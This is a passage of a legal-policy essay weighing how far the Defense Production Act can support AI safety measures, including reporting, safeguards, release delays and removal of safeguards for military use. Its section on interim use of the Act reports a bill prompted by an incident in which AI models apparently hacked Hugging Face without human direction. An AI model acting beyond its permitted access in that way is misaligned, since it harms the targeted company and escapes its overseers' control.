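Congress stated in the Act's long title, the text that introduces a law, that its aim was to "facilitate the production of goods and services necessary for the national security". The title also includes "and for other purposes", but Congress adds that phrase to almost every bill. The findings in Section 2 also begin with industry's ability to supply.

Safety rules, by contrast, usually delay a product or limit what it can do, because the developer may have to run extra tests, add filters or wait a month. Mehra argues that the 2023 reporting requirement had its means and ends backward, because it would slow AI development when the defense interest lay in staying ahead of China. Mehra adds that officials wanted "abstract knowledge", which would mostly help them write future regulations, and that there was no shortage of AI.

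The complaint about speed is weak against reporting requirements alone, because the 2024 rule would have taken little of developers' time. It is much stronger against rules that change a product or its release date.

Past practice also supports the critics. LawAI, which defends the reporting requirement, notes that during the pandemic officials used priority orders "to stimulate, rather than to prevent or regulate" production.

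Still, the Act imposes restrictions as well as promoting production. The 1950 law included wage, price and credit controls, which have since lapsed. Section 102 still forbids people to hoard materials that the President has designated as scarce. Allocation also always restricts someone, since copper that goes to a shell factory can't go to a plumber.

But all of these restraints free up goods for someone else or keep them affordable. A rule that makes a public chatbot refuse certain questions doesn't make chatbots more available to anyone. This version of the objection is stronger, and Section 102 doesn't resolve it.

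### When a safety failure is a supply failure

The military now depends on commercial models, so it is exposed to their defects. Section 107(b) calls for critical technology items to be available "from reliable sources when needed". A model that an enemy can manipulate with crafted input is of little use when needed, even if the developer can deliver it the same day. Mehra largely accepts this, warning that AI in defense without "robust designs capable of resisting manipulation" could be "a greater liability than an asset".

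A dangerous model can also suddenly become unavailable, as happened in June 2026 with the export controls on Anthropic. Any defense contractor that had built the public version into a product would have had to replace it quickly. If better safeguards would have made the controls unnecessary, they would have protected the supply of the model as well as the public.

The supply argument is weaker for the theft of a model's weights than for the theft of a missile, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. The theft can still harm the military indirectly, since the thief can study the copy to find inputs that make it fail and use them against the American version. An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to alter them, which would be a direct supply problem. The more common worry, that the thief will use the model to attack other people, has nothing to do with supply.

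These arguments cover only models that the armed forces or their suppliers rely on, including public versions built on the same weights.

Section 107(b) also lists no remedy that resembles a rule about how a supplier treats its other customers, though the list is open-ended ("may include").

### Terrorism as a stated policy

Congress declared in Section 2 that officials should use the Act to make the country less vulnerable to terrorist attacks. This declaration, which doesn't mention supply, is the most direct answer to the argument from purpose. If officials may use the Act against terrorism, then the Act addresses more than shortages.

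The declaration, however, concerns only how officials should use "authorities under this Act" and creates no new ones. A president who worries that a model could help terrorists make a pathogen can subpoena test results, require companies to fill vaccine orders first, or pay a company to expand production of an antidote. He can stop the developer from selling the model only if a provision authorizes it.

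The next item in the same list addresses a security concern that, like the one about AI developers, involves how private firms arrange their own business. Congress wanted companies to spread their factories around the country so that one attack could not destroy too much capacity. It told the government to "encourage" this dispersal but did not let the government require it.

Section 708 may best fit an anti-terrorism purpose, because it lets the President approve voluntary agreements after finding a threat, even without a shortage. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use it to adopt shared safety standards, or even to pause or pace increases in the size of their training runs. It would be odd to use a production law to protect an agreement to produce less. But the statute's text allows such an agreement more easily than a compulsory pause, and the companies would have consented.

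### Safety results as a measure of capability

Section 705 covers studies of industry's "capabilities" to support the national defense, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal treated safety as part of capability. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) read the provision more narrowly. Ball is a fellow at the Mercatus Center, which also published Mehra's brief, and Frazier directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" that helps officials administer the Act, and they think an inquiry under it should look for weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model to the government "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

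Their conclusion is about handing over the model itself, and it is less convincing for records. Even for the model, the President could argue that testing counts as inspection, because Section 705 lets him inspect a person's "premises or property" as well as books and records. But the inspection would still have to help administer the Act or support an industry study.

A fair test of whether a safety question fits the Act is whether someone buying the model for defense would want the answer. Such a buyer would ask how often the model makes mistakes, how easily outsiders can manipulate it, and who can access the weights. The buyer would care less about tests of whether the model could help an amateur make nerve gas, so a demand for those results has to be justified on terrorism or emergency preparedness grounds.

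Officials already ask manufacturers about testing. The November 2026 survey on 3D printing, which Newsroom America reposted, is partly about barriers to qualification, the approval a part needs before the military will use it. Asking an AI developer how its model performs under attack is similar. But officials are using the 3D printing survey to look for obstacles the government could remove, while critics expect the AI survey to lead to new obstacles.

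LawAI also finds it odd that the 2023 requirement made AI developers report indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment. It notes that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected to collecting such data in peacetime, saying it would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but in Section 2 Congress told agencies that buy for national defense to "continuously assess" what industry can produce. That supports repeated questions, especially if the Pentagon helps ask them.

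Two conditions in Section 705 show the kind of inquiry Congress had in mind. Officials must define an inquiry's scope and purpose before starting it, and they must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

The rule about existing data could matter a good deal for AI. According to Ball and Frazier, the leading developers already let the Commerce Department's AI testing center examine their models. The more the center learns from these voluntary tests, the harder it becomes to justify a subpoena for the same facts.

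Section 705's confidentiality rule suits a survey but would hinder a safety regulator. Officials who learned from a developer's report that a model could hack into pumping stations might need a presidential determination before sharing the report with a water company.

### The comparison with Sections 721 and 104(b)

Section 721 is the best evidence that the Act can regulate private conduct. It comes from a 1988 amendment and lets the President block a foreign purchase of an American company if the purchase threatens national security. The government can also approve a purchase on conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive data. An AI developer with foreign investors could already face security rules under the Act.

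However, Section 721 uses a "national security" test instead of the Section 702 definition. A separate committee must review each deal by set deadlines, and before blocking one the President must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might endanger national security and that other laws don't give him adequate power. The Congressional Research Service treats this system as distinct from the rest of the Act, and Section 721 doesn't lapse at the Act's sunset date.

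When Congress wanted to stop private transactions, it specified in Section 721 which ones, on what evidence and by when. It wrote nothing comparable for the release of a dangerous product. This isn't conclusive, since Congress often adds a specific power without thinking about what its general ones already cover. But if a president could use Title I to halt any private deal that endangered the country, Section 721 would have been largely unnecessary.

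Section 104(b) deals with dangerous technology directly by limiting the government's power to compel chemical and biological warfare work. Congress evidently assumed that Title I could otherwise compel such work. It was worried that a company might have to help make weapons, and it gave the government no power to stop a company from making something dangerous on its own initiative.

The limit could matter for AI. Suppose the Pentagon used a priority order to obtain a model without its safeguards on biological questions. If the developer had to help the military use it for work on biological weapons, the President or a cabinet-level designee would have to authorize the order. An order to run new tests of whether a model can design pathogens might also need that authorization, because the section also covers "other involvement" in such capabilities. However, a court could decide that testing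 for a danger is not involvement in warfare. A demand under Section 705 for existing results would not need the authorization, since Section 104(b) applies only to Title I.

### Which demands strain the Act most?

A court that suspects a president of using an old law for a new purpose may apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording in the law. Mehra cites the Supreme Court's test in *West Virginia v. EPA*, under which judges consider the "history and breadth" of the power an agency asserts and that power's economic and political significance. Since 1950 presidents have used Title I mainly to speed up and direct production. Given that history, a priority order for software raises little suspicion, but a licensing system for AI models would raise a lot. Mehra notes that the doctrine has less force where a president also relies on his own constitutional powers, as in foreign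 affairs. That would help a president defend a demand about Chinese hacking more than one about the safety of a chatbot for students.

The table ranks the likely demands, from the easiest to defend to the hardest.

| Demand | Provision | How one has to read the Act | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report existing test results | Section 705 | Safety is part of what industry can deliver | Slight |
| Add set safeguards to models sold for defense | Section 101(a), or an ordinary contract | The government may specify what it orders | Slight by contract, moderate by order |
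| Drop contract limits on military use | Section 101(a) | The President may set the terms for something the military needs | Moderate |
| Retrain a model to remove its safeguards | Section 101(a) | The President may order a new product | Heavy |
| Add set safeguards to public models | Sections 101(a) and 704 | Preventing misuse is enough, without any supply | Heavy |
| Delay a public release | Section 101(a) | A power to allocate includes a power to withhold | Heaviest |

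**Reporting.** A reporting requirement changes neither the product nor its release date, so even a narrow reading of the Act can support one. Mehra would expect courts to defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if its purpose were to guard against foreign adversaries. An order to run new tests is harder to defend than an order to hand over existing results, because Section 705 is about obtaining information and the developer doesn't have the new results yet.

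**Adopting safeguards.** The Pentagon can write safeguards into its contracts without using the Act, as any buyer can. If it tried to impose them on an unwilling developer by priority order, it would be unclear, as with forced retraining, whether Title I covers products a company doesn't already make. Title III would be less coercive. LawAI points out that the government could attach conditions to subsidies, though the richest developers may not want the money.

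For public models, the government might rely on Section 704, which lets the President issue regulations "appropriate to carry out this Act". A court would still have to decide whether the regulations serve the Act's purpose. LawAI describes two bolder schemes under Title I. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that meet licensing requirements, or it could order unlicensed developers to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models. LawAI calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely.

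The chip scheme at least has some support in the text, since Section 101(a) allows conditions on an allocation. But a condition should have something to do with getting the chips to national defense. If the chips go to a developer making a shopping assistant, and the condition is that the assistant be safe, neither the allocation nor the condition serves the military.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* used the phrase "backdoor licensing regime" about the 2023 order. That order required reports but gave nobody the power to refuse permission. The phrase would describe the chip scheme quite accurately, though.

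**Delaying a release.** Section 101(b) is a serious obstacle here because it requires a finding of scarcity before the government can control the civilian market. A model that its developer is about to sell to the public is hard to call scarce. The government might reply that Section 101(b) covers only materials, and that a model run on the developer's own computers is a service. On that reading, Congress protected the civilian market for materials such as aluminum but not the market for services, which is possible but seems unlikely to have been deliberate.

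Delaying a model's public release is easier to defend if someone else gets the model in the meantime. Suppose the government placed a priority order for early access on behalf of power companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their systems. If the developer had too little computing capacity to serve both the power companies and the public, the public would wait, and the delay would be a side effect of supplying the power companies. The voluntary framework in the June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, similarly gives trusted partners early access to covered models to strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the Act, though, the government could not easily justify further delay once the power companies had what they needed.

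**Removing safeguards.** When the military is the customer, a demand to remove safeguards fits the Act's purpose better than any rule for public models does, though it may be more alarming. The doubts are about whether the Act gives the government the power to make this demand, and Rozenshtein finds them much greater for retraining than for contract terms. Section 707 slightly supports developers, because it forbids a company to impose "different terms and conditions" on priority orders than on comparable orders. A developer that applies the same usage limits to everyone obeys that rule. This suggests that Congress expected the government to buy on the usual terms, but it doesn't prove that the government can never demand better ones.

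The Act's text therefore better supports a president who wants a developer to do more for the military than one who wants it to offer less to the public.

### Using an imperfect law in the meantime

Defenders of the Act mostly concede that it fits AI safety poorly but argue that it is available. LawAI answers "no" to whether existing laws can support full oversight of frontier models, and it thinks a president should not normally create a licensing system without Congress. But it wrote that new legislation might be "many months or even years away", and that until then the government would have to use the powers it had. Baker makes a related case in the preamble to his 2021 brief for CSET, the Georgetown research center. He would keep the strongest powers for emergencies, such as a war or a rival's decisive breakthrough in AI, but wants them debated early so that companies know what to expect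 and Congress can fix the gaps before anyone needs the law.

Congress has considered several replacements but appears to have passed none. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft on transparency and security testing. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, inadvertently and without human direction. They seem to have doubted that the department already had the power to shut down such systems.

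Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress by January 2025. Only a handful became law, and those mostly promoted research. That record is probably neither a reason for presidents to act alone nor a sign that Congress doesn't want restraints, because most bills on most subjects fail.

Beyond the legal arguments, the National Taxpayers Union fears that if a president can declare any industry relevant to defense, companies will hesitate to build factories in the United States. It quotes Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" after its use in California's energy crisis. The group wants Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly and to approve new interpretations. Its worry about investment is reasonable for Title I orders but less so for reporting requirements, which don't let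 the government take over factories.

Later events have weakened part of the group's argument. The group doubted that AI could pose the dangers listed in the 2023 order, and pointed to a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard, and the British government's 2026 hacking tests directly concern one of those dangers.

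Ball and Frazier propose the most practical alternative, in which developers would let the Commerce Department's center test new models two or three weeks before general release. If the tests found a serious danger, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could spend money from an existing emergency fund to help cities, utilities and businesses prepare. They think companies would agree because none would want to be the developer that skipped the test before a disaster.

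The administration soon chose something similar in its June order, but ten days later it used export controls against Anthropic. Officials were evidently unwilling to rely on goodwill alone.

The plan also stretches the law. To unlock the fund, the agency's director must find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a powerful hacking model would probably qualify. But a release is not itself an incident, and before anyone has misused the model, it is hard to say which specific incident is likely.

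The argument for making do with the Act is strongest for reporting requirements, where a mistake does little harm and officials learn things that would help Congress write a better law. It is weakest for orders to delay releases. Courts could strike down such an order within weeks, perhaps while the dangerous model was still awaiting release, and the government would then have neither the order nor the developer's cooperation.
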